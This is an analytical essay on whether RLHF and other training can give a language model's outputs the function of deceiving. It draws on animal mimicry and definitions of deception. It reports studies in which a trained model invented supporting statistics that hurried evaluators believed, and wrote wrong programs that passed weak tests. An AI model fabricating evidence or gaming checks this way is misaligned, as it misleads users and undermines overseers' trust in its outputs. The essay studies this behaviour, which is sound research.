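# How to judge whether training gave an AI model's outputs the function of deceiving

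## Deception without intent, functions, and how language models are trained

A trait is functionally deceptive, meaning that its function is to deceive, when it exists because it caused false beliefs, or simpler false representations, in those who perceived it. This holds whether or not anyone intended the deception. Biologists and philosophers developed the idea for animals and plants. It also suits large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because developers train them by favouring some outputs over others, and because nobody yet has a reliable way to establish what a model intends, or whether it intends anything.

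### A wrong answer that people believed

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer questions about long passages. For a question about open-access journals, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. It chose the wrong one and argued loosely that free access would somehow leave publishers with more money. After a further round of training, it chose the same wrong answer and supported it with invented evidence, including a claimed gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. A human evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as a reason.

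The training between the two versions was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of earlier outputs decide which outputs become more likely. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one setup and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, though the model's answers were correct about as often as before. In a parallel test with computer programs, the share of wrong programs accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

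How far this reflects ordinary training is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute the result to major bugs in the training setup. The software cut the passages so short that some 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and the network that scored the answers was not given the passages. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three setups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests on people. In a control run, they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the score rose, so the cut passages alone may not explain the original result. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how much it affects models under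 standard training. The flawed setup still helps illustrate the question of what to call such answers, because without the passages, training could reward little except persuasiveness.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top rating, a 48% increase on the baseline. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and palters (true statements that suggest something false) also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. However, these are counts of wording, and a reader can recognize a weasel word without coming to believe anything false.

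Suppose training did make some wrong answers more common because they convinced people. Is that deception? A person who made up statistics to defend a wrong answer would be deceiving, and the model's output looks much the same. The output also looks like a mistake, because the model got the passage wrong. Someone might also reject both "deception" and "mistake", because a program produced text and a hurried reader drew a bad conclusion from it.

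### Intention, and the problem of error

The usual definition of deception requires intent. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats as traditional, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The deceiver need not say anything false, or anything at all. For example, a householder can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase to make the thief think the house will be empty. But the attempt has to succeed, so someone who sees through it has not been deceived.

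Definitions of deception that require intention do so to exclude accidents. Without that requirement, a dictionary definition such as "to cause to believe what is false" would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver. It would also count a woman who tells a friend about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, when the friend thinks of C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say that she deceived her friend inadvertently. Many others reserve "deceive" for intended cases and would say that she misled him. On that usage, "mislead" is the right verb for the title of Wen and colleagues' paper, and whether the model deceived anyone remains open.

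The definition works fairly well for people but badly for certain female fireflies, which copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, take this as a clear case of deception by an animal that surely has no intentions about anyone's beliefs.

Most people would confidently say that the firefly doesn't intend to deceive, but there is no agreed way to find out whether a language model does. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, point out that asking the model would not be enough, since nobody would know whether to trust the reply. Looking inside the model hasn't settled the question either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had identified bad programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately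 trained to write flawed code, but on the RLHF model the probe did little better than guessing. This failure is compatible both with a model that intended nothing and with one whose intentions the probe missed.

The philosopher Thomas Carson weakens the belief condition for deception, so that the deceiver need only lack the belief that the claim is true. Under his definition, a man with no view about a bridge's safety deceives a woman if he intentionally convinces her that it is safe and it turns out to be dangerous. A judge using this definition would not need to ask whether the model believed its statistics to be false, but would still need to determine whether it had the required intention.

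If a definition of deception drops the requirement of intention without replacing it, it also counts accidents as deception. Artiga and Paternotte hold that any account of deception must distinguish it from error, and they regard this as uncontroversial. In their example, subordinate capuchin monkeys sometimes give a predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts dominant animals and leaves more food for the caller. A capuchin may also give the alarm because it mistakes something else for a predator. The listeners hear the same call and are misled in the same way, but this second monkey has made an error and has not deceived anyone.

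Language models also make plain errors. Suppose a model names the wrong capital of a country because its training text did, and a trusting reader believes it. If that were deception, every convincing wrong answer would be, and the word would no longer be useful. A definition that doesn't rely on intention therefore needs another way to distinguish the wrong capital from the invented statistics. Kenton and colleagues use benefit to the signaller, which for a model could mean a higher reward, while Artiga and Paternotte use function.

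### What a function is

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why hearts exist. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well survived and left descendants with hearts. So pumping is the heart's function, and the noise is a side effect. "Etiology" means causal history, and an etiological function is the effect of a trait that explains why the trait exists or persists.

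Larry Wright gave the idea its first developed philosophical defence in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, his formula has two parts. The function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a result of X's being there, and
- X is there because it results in Z.

The formula counts too many things as functions, as Wright later conceded. Suppose a man grips a live pole and the current keeps his hand from opening. The current flows because he is holding on, and he is holding on because the current flows, so the formula implies that his grip is for conducting electricity, which nobody would say. Most later etiological theories avoid this problem by defining a thing's function as what things of its type were selected for. Natural selection is the standard case, though several philosophers allow other kinds.

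The same account applies to artefacts, with a maker's purpose in place of natural selection. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on the car because they remove water. If the developers did not intend the invented statistics, as Wen and colleagues maintain, any deceptive function the statistics have would have to come from what the training process favoured.

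A thing's function differs from a use it happens to have. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why people have noses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) notes that accounts of function are commonly meant to distinguish the two. They are also commonly meant to allow for malfunction. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that function comes from what earlier glands did. Theories that leave out history have trouble accounting for malfunction. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, so a heart that cannot circulate enough blood lacks that function rather than failing at it.

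The etiological account of function distinguishes deception from error without relying on intention. Capuchins have alarm calls because, often enough, the calls went with real predators. When one monkey calls by mistake, the false state it causes doesn't help explain why capuchins have the calls. The firefly's imitation of another species' flash, however, exists because it fooled males of that species. Since functions can go unfulfilled, a trait may have the function of causing false states even when a particular receiver (whoever perceives the trait and may be misled) sees through it. Saying that a trait has a function describes its history without assigning blame, and no "ought" follows from that alone.

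Whether the invented statistics were deceptive therefore depends on whether training made such answers more common because they left people with false beliefs.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a network with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Training changes the weights, usually in several phases, though developers vary the order and repeat steps.

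In the first phase, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a vast amount of existing text, much of it from the web. Software adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. Kenton and colleagues observe that such text contains many biases and factual inaccuracies. No one judges the model's outputs at this stage, and false sentences are used as targets in the same way as true ones.

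Supervised fine-tuning continues training in much the same way, but on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants. For the questions about passages, Wen and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study. The resulting version produced the loose argument about publishers.

The next stage is preference training, of which RLHF is the best-known form. People, here called raters, judge outputs. On Chatbot Arena, the source of judgments for one of the setups, users enter a prompt, read replies from two different models and indicate which is better. Human judgment is too expensive to collect for every output, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict it. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring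 answers become more likely. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time approves of it, and what score it gets in training. Only the score affects the weights. If raters tend to favor confident statistics, the reward model can learn the same tendency, and training can then exploit it.

Some tasks need no rater, because software can check the result. In reinforcement learning on these tasks, the model is rewarded when its answer matches a known one or when its program passes unit tests, which run the program on set inputs and check the outputs. A weak check can reward wrong answers. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, to imitate evaluators who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. When they rewarded full correctness instead, correctness improved,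 and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

The developer fixes the model's weights at release. A conversation adds to the text the model works from but does not change the weights, so one user believing an answer does not make the released model more inclined to give it. But the developer may collect users' reactions and train a later version on them.

### What could have the function

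The paragraph with the $16 billion figure is a poor candidate for having a function. The model may have written those exact words only once, after training was over, in which case nothing the words did can explain why they exist. Training altered the tendency that produced the paragraph, which is a tendency to invent supporting evidence when a prompt asks for an argument about a passage. This is an output disposition, a trained tendency to give a certain kind of output to a certain kind of prompt, and it is a better candidate for having a function.

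The programming experiment supports this view. After training, incorrect programs still passed the three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves. Because those tests had played no part in training, a general way of writing programs must have carried over.

A disposition need not be a separate part of the network, and one can describe it narrowly or broadly. For the open-access answer, "inventing economic statistics" and "sounding well supported" might both fit. The choice of description matters because raters can have good reasons to reward an answer that sounds well supported, and many such answers are true.

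A judge who wants a verdict on that answer has to work through these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What makes a trait deceptive in organisms that intend nothing?
2. Which definition of functional deception should apply, and must the deceiver gain or the receiver lose?
3. Can learning give a system functions, or can only natural selection do that?
4. Is training a model enough like natural selection for its products to have functions?
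5. Did training select for the false beliefs, or for something else that happened to bring them along?
6. Who was misled: the raters during training, the users after release, or neither?
7. What if the model had already picked up the habit in pretraining, from people who lied?
8. When the phases of training favoured a disposition for different reasons, which phase fixes its function?
9. What evidence could show why training favoured it?
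10. What can a judge still test when the training history is missing or in dispute?
11. If the verdict is functional deception, what does that justify saying or doing about the model?

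## Organisms that deceive without intending to

Most organisms that biologists describe as deceptive are mimics, which benefit because another animal reacts to their resemblance to something else. Biologists call the thing a mimic resembles its "model", but "original" avoids confusion with AI models. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless organism resembles a harmful one, and the resemblance deters predators. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, give the example of nonvenomous snakes with the coloured rings of the venomous coral snake. In aggressive mimicry, a predator resembles something that its prey would approach.

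A resemblance can mislead animals even if it spread for some other reason. To call it functionally deceptive, biologists have to show that it spread because it misled animals. They have good evidence of this for certain fireflies and orchids, but they still disagree about the eyespots on butterfly wings.

### Fireflies that answer another species' males

A male firefly of the genus *Photinus* flashes as he flies, and a perched female of his species flashes back after a characteristic delay. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, eat *Photinus* males. Naturalists knew this partly because those who kept mixed fireflies in a container overnight tended to find one *Photuris* female and the remains of the others. The naturalist Barber had also seen *Photuris* females flash back at courting *Photinus* males, and he asked whether the replies were a lure.

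The entomologist James Lloyd was searching for female *Photinus* fireflies by imitating the males' flashes with a flashlight when, on five occasions, *Photuris* females replied, as he reported in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965). One in Virginia flashed 5.5 seconds after he did, the delay of *Photinus ignitus* females at that temperature. Another, in Illinois, replied after 2.2 seconds, the known delay for *Photinus pyralis*. In Florida, Lloyd watched one female for half an hour while she answered twelve passing males. All of them approached her, eight to within a metre, and she caught the last one and began to eat him.

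Lloyd had tried several flashlight techniques on the males of one *Photinus* species without attracting any. In his fifth encounter, a *Photuris* female answered his flashlight with two long pulses after a five-second delay. When he copied her reply with the flashlight, several, but not all, of the males he tested came to it. Since the flashlight had neither the body nor the smell of a female, the pattern of light must have drawn them.

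Vencl, Blasko and Carlson (1994), in *Flash behavior of female Photuris versicolor fireflies*, presented females with simulated male flashes before and after mating. Unmated females preferred to answer the pattern of their own species, and after mating they answered other species more often than before. One would expect this if females answer other species to catch food, rather than because they mistake the males for mates. The food also provides defensive toxins that *Photuris* fireflies cannot make themselves and that protect both the female and her eggs.

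Hunting and mating overlap somewhat. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports that five males of the predatory species mated with hunting females in a Mexican forest. One of the females dropped her half-eaten prey to mate.

Hunting this way usually fails, and only nine of the 92 observations by Maquitico and colleagues ended with a capture. Females that exchanged more signals with *Photinus* males had more of them come within 5 centimetres (r = 0.65). This suggests that the replies attract males, although a female with more interested males around her also has more chances to exchange signals. Many males hovered less than a metre away for several minutes without coming closer, or dropped out of the air when the female approached. This caution makes sense if enough males died following false replies for selection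 to favour wary ones.

The low capture rate doesn't count against a deceptive function, because a trait can persist on occasional successes. The males' response to females' replies can persist in the same way. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) describes how Lloyd followed 199 *Photinus* males for a total of 10.9 miles. Two females of their own species and eleven *Photuris* females answered them, so a reply in that sample was more than five times as likely to come from a predator as from a mate. But a male that ignored every reply would leave no offspring, so even rare true replies can maintain the response. Biologists who call a receiver's response reliable therefore cannot always mean that it is usually right.

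How closely the females copy their prey is less clear. Vencl and colleagues found that individual *Photuris versicolor* females differed in their timing, and that their delays had little in common with those of other species in the area. They suggest that a female matches her timing to any rhythmic flashing. But El-Hani and colleagues say the same species can imitate the signals of four prey species and adjust its reply to the male in front of it. Lloyd held, in a related dispute, that nobody can properly observe firefly communication in captive insects. *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* (2022) left open whether the Mexican species is a mimic, because nobody had yet compared its hunting signals with those of *Photinus* females. A female could lure males with a poorly matched reply if it has the features they check for.

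### Orchids that smell like female insects

*Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum* (2024) gives an estimate that about a third of orchid species attract pollinators without rewarding them. Most of these species have flowers that resemble ones with nectar. In at least 22 genera, the flowers instead resemble female insects and attract males.

*Ophrys*, a mainly Mediterranean orchid genus, is the best-studied example. A male bee or wasp lands on the enlarged petal at the front of the flower and tries to mate with it, and packets of pollen stick to his body. If he then tries to mate with another flower of the same species, the pollen can reach its stigma. So the plant reproduces only if he makes the mistake twice, as *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species* points out, and this works much less often than offering nectar. Males also tend to lose interest within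 a few minutes, according to *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid*.

The link between the plant's success and the insect's error is unusually direct. The flower has no nectar to bring the male back, and his attempt to mate moves the pollen. The resemblance could still be mainly a human impression, with the males responding to something else, so researchers needed to find out what attracts them.

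A Swedish research programme began studying the question in 1948. Its early field experiments, described in *Identification of (Z)-8-Heptadecene and n-Pentadecane as Electrophysiologically Active Compounds in Ophrys insectifera*, identified scent as the key factor. But a flower's scent can contain hundreds of compounds, and for a long time nobody could tell which of them mattered. In later work reviewed in *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*, researchers analysed the female insect's scent first, so they knew what to look for in the flower's. They then separated the scents of *Ophrys sphegodes* and of females of its pollinator, the bee *Andrena nigroaenea*, into their compounds and measured the electrical response of a male's antenna to each one. The antennae responded to 16 compounds found in both the flower and the female.

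The review treats the antennal results as refuting an earlier hypothesis that *Ophrys* flowers make only second-class attractants, weaker than those of real females. But a response in the antenna shows only that a male can detect a compound, and he might detect it without trying to mate. The researchers therefore combined the recordings with field tests of behaviour to identify compounds that affect what the males do. They did the same for *Ophrys speculum* and the wasp that pollinates it. Such field tests often use a scented dummy without the flower's colour and shape, to show what the scent can do alone.

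Sexual deception has also evolved independently several times, on different continents. If the match with female insects were a by-product of some other use of these compounds in the plants, we would not expect to find it so often in flowers that males try to mate with.

### Eyespots on butterflies and moths

Many butterflies and moths have eyespots, which are rings of contrasting colour around a dark centre. Small ones may draw a bird's peck away from the body. Large ones seem to stop birds from attacking, and biologists have two main explanations. The eye mimicry hypothesis is that birds mistake the spots for the eyes of a predator such as an owl. The conspicuousness hypothesis is that birds avoid bold or unfamiliar patterns in general, and that any likeness to eyes is a coincidence.

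Either hypothesis could explain why insects with eyespots survive, so counting the survivors cannot show which is right. Only the first clearly involves deception, because a bird that backs away from something bright and strange need not represent anything falsely.

Much of the evidence that eyespots deter predators by being conspicuous comes from field experiments by Stevens and colleagues, who placed artificial prey baited with mealworms on tree trunks. *Eyespots in Automeris Moths Mimic Sympatric Owl Species* (Skojec, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that prey with spots survived about as well as prey with bars of the same contrast, and that making the markings more like eyes gave no further protection.

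In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of eyespot anti-predator mechanisms*, Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues (2024) pooled 270 results from 33 studies that compared boldly patterned prey with plain or camouflaged prey. They combined birds' reactions and prey survival into a single measure of predator avoidance.

| Pattern on the prey | Average increase in predator avoidance |
|---|---|
| Any bold pattern | 22% |
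| Eyespots | 24% |
| Other bold patterns | 17% (not statistically significant) |

The difference between how well eyespots and other patterns deterred birds could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57). Larger patterns deterred birds more, and a single pattern worked at least as well as a pair. Mizuno and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours conspicuousness as the explanation.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because 71% of the results for "other" patterns came from circles. A bird that mistakes a ringed spot for an eye might also mistake a plain circle for one, so the comparison could show little difference even if eyespots work by mimicking eyes. The selection criteria also excluded studies that showed birds real predator eyes or used bright, contrasting patterns as the control. Those studies can test the two hypotheses most directly.

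Mizuno and colleagues discuss one such experiment, by De Bona and colleagues, but it is missing from the list of included studies. Great tits saw animated images of an owl butterfly, *Caligo martia*. The butterfly's pair of eyespots deterred the birds as much as real owl eyes did, and more than less eye-like circles with equal contrast. If conspicuousness alone explained this, the circles should have deterred them equally. In a separate field experiment, the artificial prey with the most eye-like spots survived best. But resting owl butterflies close their wings, so a wild bird usually sees one eyespot at a time rather than two side by side, as on an owl's face.

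The newest evidence for mimicry comes from neural networks rather than birds. *Automeris* moths hide their eyespots at rest and uncover them when disturbed. Skojec and colleagues trained networks to tell photographs of these moths from those of owls, and the most complex networks classified 60% of the moth images as owls. Networks that had to distinguish owls from the imperial moth, which has no eyespots, had a median accuracy of 87.5%. But the networks' mistakes are poor evidence of what a bird would do, and they depended on the design of the network. When *Automeris* were the only moths in the training set, networks with an extra layer got better at telling moths from owls as they learned more complex patterns.

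Their geographical finding bears more directly on why the eyespots evolved. Moths tended to look more like the owls whose range overlapped more with their own. The conspicuousness hypothesis doesn't predict this, since a bold pattern should work whatever the local owls look like. But the correlation between overlap and visual difference was weak (−0.22), so overlap accounts for only about 5% of the variation. That figure also excludes pairs whose ranges did not overlap, which made the correlation stronger.

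Eyespots may well work by mimicking eyes in some species and by being conspicuous in others. A given species' eyespots are known to protect it, but we won't know whether they do so by deceiving birds until someone compares them with equally bold patterns that birds do not take for eyes.

### Showing that success depends on the error

The case for deception rests on the same three points in fireflies and orchids. The receiver has a response that normally benefits it, such as approaching a female's signal. The mimic resembles that signal closely enough to trigger the response by mistake. And there is evidence that the mimic succeeds because of this mistake. For eyespots, the third point is still disputed. The most useful experiments change only the resemblance, as the great tit experiment did with its contrasting circles.

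These experiments are on living animals, but a behaviour's function depends on what happened to their ancestors. The first false replies by *Photuris* females may not have been adaptations. Lloyd thought the females most likely began by preying on species whose signals were already similar to their own. This accidental resemblance could have brought in a few meals, and selection would then have kept and refined it. To infer this history from present behaviour, biologists have to assume that earlier males responded much as males do now. The assumption is more plausible because females change their behaviour after mating and their prey are cautious, and both traits look like products of long predation.

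Researchers could test the language model's invented $16 billion figure much as experiments with contrasting circles tested eyespots. Raters would compare the answer containing the figure with one that was just as long, fluent and confident but contained no false evidence. If they liked both equally, the style could explain the reward, much as boldness could explain the protection eyespots give.

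### Cases at the boundary

Stick insects look like twigs, so predators overlook them. Imitating an inanimate object in this way is called masquerade. Many definitions of animal deception require a false signal, and on a common definition, a signal works because the receiver's response evolved along with it. Predators did not evolve to ignore twigs in response to stick insects, so the insects' resemblance to twigs isn't a signal by that definition. Artiga and Paternotte argue that such cases are plainly deceptive and that deception therefore doesn't require a signal. Their other examples include a cichlid fish in Lake Malawi that plays dead and attacks the small scavengers that come to feed on it.

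Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike, and both taste unpleasant. A bird that eats one learns to avoid both, so each species benefits from the other's presence. Biologists call this Müllerian mimicry. Whether it deceives depends on what the bird represents when it sees a viceroy. The bird is mistaken if it represents a monarch in particular, but not if it represents only something unpleasant to eat. Artiga and Paternotte hold that the resemblance typically hides which species is present without causing a false representation, which they regard as less than deception.

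Disruptive coloration breaks up an animal's outline, so predators have trouble making out its shape. The animal benefits from the predator's error, but its markings do not copy anything. Artiga and Paternotte define deception as a kind of mimicry, so they do not count disruptive coloration as deception.

Camouflage that matches the background is harder to classify. A flat-tailed gecko copies the appearance of the surface it rests on. If a hungry bird looks at that surface and represents it as having no prey on it, the gecko's colouring maintains a false representation, and Artiga and Paternotte would count the colouring as deceptive. But the bird may represent nothing about prey at all, in which case it has only failed to notice the gecko.

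## Choosing a definition of functional deception

Whether the gecko deceives the bird depends partly on how deception is defined, and the same is true of a language model and its users. Several definitions don't require intention. Nearly all of these involve a receiver who gets something wrong, but they differ in how they exclude plain errors. Some require that the deceiver benefits, and others that the trait has the function of misleading.

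### Benefit to the deceiver

Biologists have mostly relied on benefit. In a definition by the biologists Searcy and Nowicki (2005), as Kenton and colleagues set it out, an animal's signal is deceptive if

- a receiver registers something, Y, from the signaller,
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and
- X is not in fact the case.

The firefly's false reply fits the definition. The male's approach lets the *Photuris* female eat him, and approaching would be appropriate if the flash came from a female of his own species.

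Other definitions also require harm to the receiver. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it shifts probabilities the wrong way, and as deception only if signals of that type also systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

Artiga and Paternotte point out that biologists need clauses like these to tell deception from error without appealing to intention. But a benefit to the signaler in a single case isn't enough. When a capuchin mistakenly gives a predator alarm, the others run, as they should if there were a predator, and the caller may get more food. If it does, this honest mistake meets all of Searcy and Nowicki's conditions. Requiring a systematic benefit, as Skyrms does, excludes the mistake only if mistaken calls rarely benefit the caller, and they might benefit it as much as deliberate false alarms do.

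### Lies that help the listener

Artiga and Paternotte reject both benefit and harm as requirements for deception. When other prey are plentiful, a predator that overlooks a stick insect loses almost nothing, yet the insect's appearance still deceives it. They also cite Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it deceived him, whether or not he lost anything by holding back.

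Searcy and Nowicki already leave harm out of their definition. Dropping the requirement that the deceiver benefits is more controversial, and Artiga and Paternotte start their argument for it with human lies. A lie can help both the liar and the listener, hurt both, or help one and hurt the other. In a study of white lies by Erat and Gneezy, a "non-negligible fraction" of participants were willing to tell a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. Such a lie still deceives the person who believes it, even though the liar ends up worse off.

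Artiga and Paternotte think that animals could deceive in all these ways too. They found no real examples of animals whose deception harms the deceiver or helps the receiver, so they invented some:

- **Altruistic deception.** Some members of a species become able to detect an elusive predator, and they warn the others with an existing alarm call for a different one. The group flees in a way that suits the other danger, which is still better than anything else it would have done. The caller becomes easier to spot.
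- **Spiteful deception.** An ant marks its queen with the scent that normally signals an intruder, and the other workers kill her. Making the scent harms the ant, and the workers lose a queen they are related to.

Another hypothetical organism gets cows to swallow it along with a dead ant and then helps their digestion, though it is hard to say what the cows get wrong.

These animal cases are weaker than the human one. Someone could object that the alarm call now means "one of the two predators is near", which is true. Artiga and Paternotte reply that the group's way of fleeing suits only the original predator. They also suggest that such a call could spread because it saves the caller's relatives, who share its genes. A biologist who counts that as a benefit to the caller could reject the claim that the caller gains nothing, and so keep the benefit clause. White lies are harder to explain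 away, but they involve an intention to deceive, so they don't settle how to define deception without intention.

Artiga and Paternotte accept that deception usually helps the deceiver and hurts the deceived. False representations tend to lead to worse decisions, and traits tend to spread when they help whoever has them. A field biologist can therefore treat benefit and harm as signs of deception without making them part of the definition.

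### Function in place of benefit

In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte call a state deceptive if and only if

- it has the etiological function of causing a misinformative state, or of keeping someone from acquiring a particular piece of information, and
- it does lead to a misinformative state.

The function requirement excludes the capuchin's honest mistake even if the mistake pays, because misleading is not what the call is for.

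The other requirement is there because "deceive", like "convince", implies success. Artiga and Paternotte mention that a full theory might also need to restrict how the false state comes about. For example, some parasites act on the nervous systems of small crustaceans and make them swim at the surface, where predators find them. It would be odd to call this "deception" even if it involved a false representation.

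This account doesn't specify who benefits, so it can cover both white lies and deception by fireflies. Artiga and Paternotte consider that an advantage, partly because it is often difficult to tell whether a monkey or an ape intends to deceive. A definition that covers both intentional and unintentional deception lets an observer classify the behaviour without deciding which it is. It is also difficult to tell whether a language model intends to deceive.

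### What counts as a false state

*Deception* leaves the meaning of "misinformative state" open, and Birch (2019) and Fallis and Lewis (2021) argued that the obvious readings fail. Artiga and Paternotte recount the objections in *Deception as Mimicry*. If the phrase means a false belief, nothing could deceive insects and reptiles, which probably have no beliefs, and the account would exclude many of the cases it was meant to cover. If it means a state that makes something untrue more probable, too much counts as deception. For example, the sight of a monarch butterfly makes it more probable that a viceroy is present, so the monarch would count as deceptive even though it only hides which species it is.

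Their revised definition, which replaces the disputed phrase, says that a state is deceptive if and only if it has the function of causing a false representational state in the receiver by being a partial copy of an original. A representational state here is anything that is about some aspect of the world and can be accurate or inaccurate. It need not involve concepts or sophisticated thought. On one simple theory they mention, an animal represents a situation when it has an internal mechanism whose function is to produce a particular state in that situation. A male firefly could meet this condition. Selection shaped his response to females of his own species, so the state that makes him fly down is false when the reply came from a predator.

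The revision answers both objections if a suitable theory of representation is available. Under it, insects can be deceived as long as they have such simple states. It also excludes the monarch, provided that the bird represents only something unpleasant to eat. But if the male firefly's state meant "a mate or a predator", it would be true either way, and the clearest case of deception in nature would no longer count as deception. Artiga and Paternotte say that a theory of content must rule out such either-or meanings, and they name several theories that might. Their answer therefore depends on theories that philosophers still dispute.

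A false weather forecast may only make someone more confident of a belief they already had. Artiga and Paternotte therefore concede that raising the probability of a false representation might be enough for deception. The monarch could then seem to count as deceptive after all, because a bird might become more confident that it is looking at a viceroy. The function requirement still excludes the monarch if its colours spread because birds learned to expect a bad taste, since that expectation is accurate.

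Most of this difficulty disappears when people read a language model's output, because people have beliefs. A rater who accepts an invented statistic believes something false in the ordinary sense.

The revision also changes how the definition treats silence. *Deception* allowed that keeping someone from learning something might be enough. *Deception as Mimicry* excludes this, because otherwise nearly all mimicry would be deceptive, but it counts anything that maintains an existing false representation. For example, a model that doesn't mention a drug's side effects leaves a patient ignorant, which isn't enough under the revised definition. The omission would count if the patient already believed the drug had none and the answer was written to preserve that belief.

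The copying requirement is less useful for text, because almost any convincing falsehood meets it. Artiga and Paternotte allow the original to be something that never existed. A caterpillar can resemble a snake without resembling any particular species, and a liar's sentence can copy a true sentence that no honest person has ever spoken. The requirement also fits some human deception awkwardly. In a double bluff, a person truthfully tells a distrustful listener that a road is dangerous so that the listener will believe it is safe. To meet the requirement, that true statement would have to count as a copy of a lie.

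### Deception by people who don't intend it

Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, extends the functional account to human conduct. For Krstić, an organism engages in deception through some behaviour if

- the behaviour produces a certain result in a certain context,
- it produces that result by misleading,
- its function in that context is to mislead, and
- because it has this function, it contributes to misleading someone.

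A behavior's function is different from its result. A snake that plays dead misleads predators, and as a result they leave it alone. The function also depends on context. Playing dead can have the function of misleading in front of a bear, but not on stage. Similarly, a language model's tendency to invent medical trials could have different functions in answers to patients and in short stories.

Krstić's main example is belladonna, a plant whose extract some women in Renaissance Venice used to enlarge their pupils so that they would look more beautiful. People's pupils grow largest when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating, so Krstić argues that large pupils made the women attractive by giving a false impression of sexual interest. The women had no way of knowing this, so they could not have intended to give that impression. They knew that the extract made them more attractive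 but not why, much as the firefly gets a meal without knowing that she has misled her prey.

The example shows how people could deceive without intending to, but it is not a proven case. The pupil studies support a link between large pupils and sexual interest, but they do not establish that women kept using belladonna because it falsely suggested such interest. Admirers may have liked large, dark eyes for some other reason, just as birds may avoid eyespots because the spots are bold.

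Krstić also takes a narrow view of functions that not everyone shares. On this view, only a thing's nearest effect is its function, so the heart's function is to beat, and circulating blood is a result. It is unclear how to apply this to deception, because the nearest effect of playing dead is arguably looking dead, and misleading the predator comes a step later.

### One word for selection and intention

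Krstić says that a thing's function is whatever natural selection "or some comparable selection process" recently selected it for. But Krstić also holds that intentional behaviour has functions, as when someone lies about a money scheme to get another person to invest. A lie made up for one occasion need not have a history of selection, and its function seems to come from what the liar is trying to do.

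Artiga and Paternotte see selection and intention as two ways to explain why something exists, and they think either can give it a function. In their view, Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations with "that woman" had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith disagrees. Artiga and Paternotte report that he, like Ruth Millikan, thinks an item with a function must be a reproduction of an earlier item, so an intention formed once cannot give something a function.

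A broad sense of "function" lets one definition cover both people and fireflies, but it makes intention relevant again. Saying that a model's invented statistics have the function of misleading could mean that training favoured the statistics because they misled raters, that the developer wanted a model that misleads people, or that the model itself was trying to mislead. Training records could support the claim about raters, and the developer's instructions could support the claim about what the developer wanted. Neither would establish what the model was trying to do, which is a question a functional definition was supposed to make unnecessary. So anyone who says that an output has a deceptive function should also say where the function came from.

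### What AI researchers changed

Kenton and colleagues adopt Searcy and Nowicki's definition but add that withholding a signal can also deceive. Searcy and Nowicki left this out because withholding mostly matters where animals cooperate, and they aren't expected to cooperate in aggression or mate choice. Kenton and colleagues include it because they want AI systems to cooperate with people. They also count white lies, because they would rather know when an AI system says something untrue, even if the untruth is helpful.

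It is not obvious what would benefit a language model. Kenton and colleagues suggest a lower loss (the measure of error that training reduces) or a higher reward. The benefit could instead be progress towards a goal that an observer infers from how the model behaves outside its training conditions. They point out that developers choose the loss or reward and can measure it, whereas biologists must estimate evolutionary fitness. Their definition does not depend on why the model tends to produce deceptive outputs.

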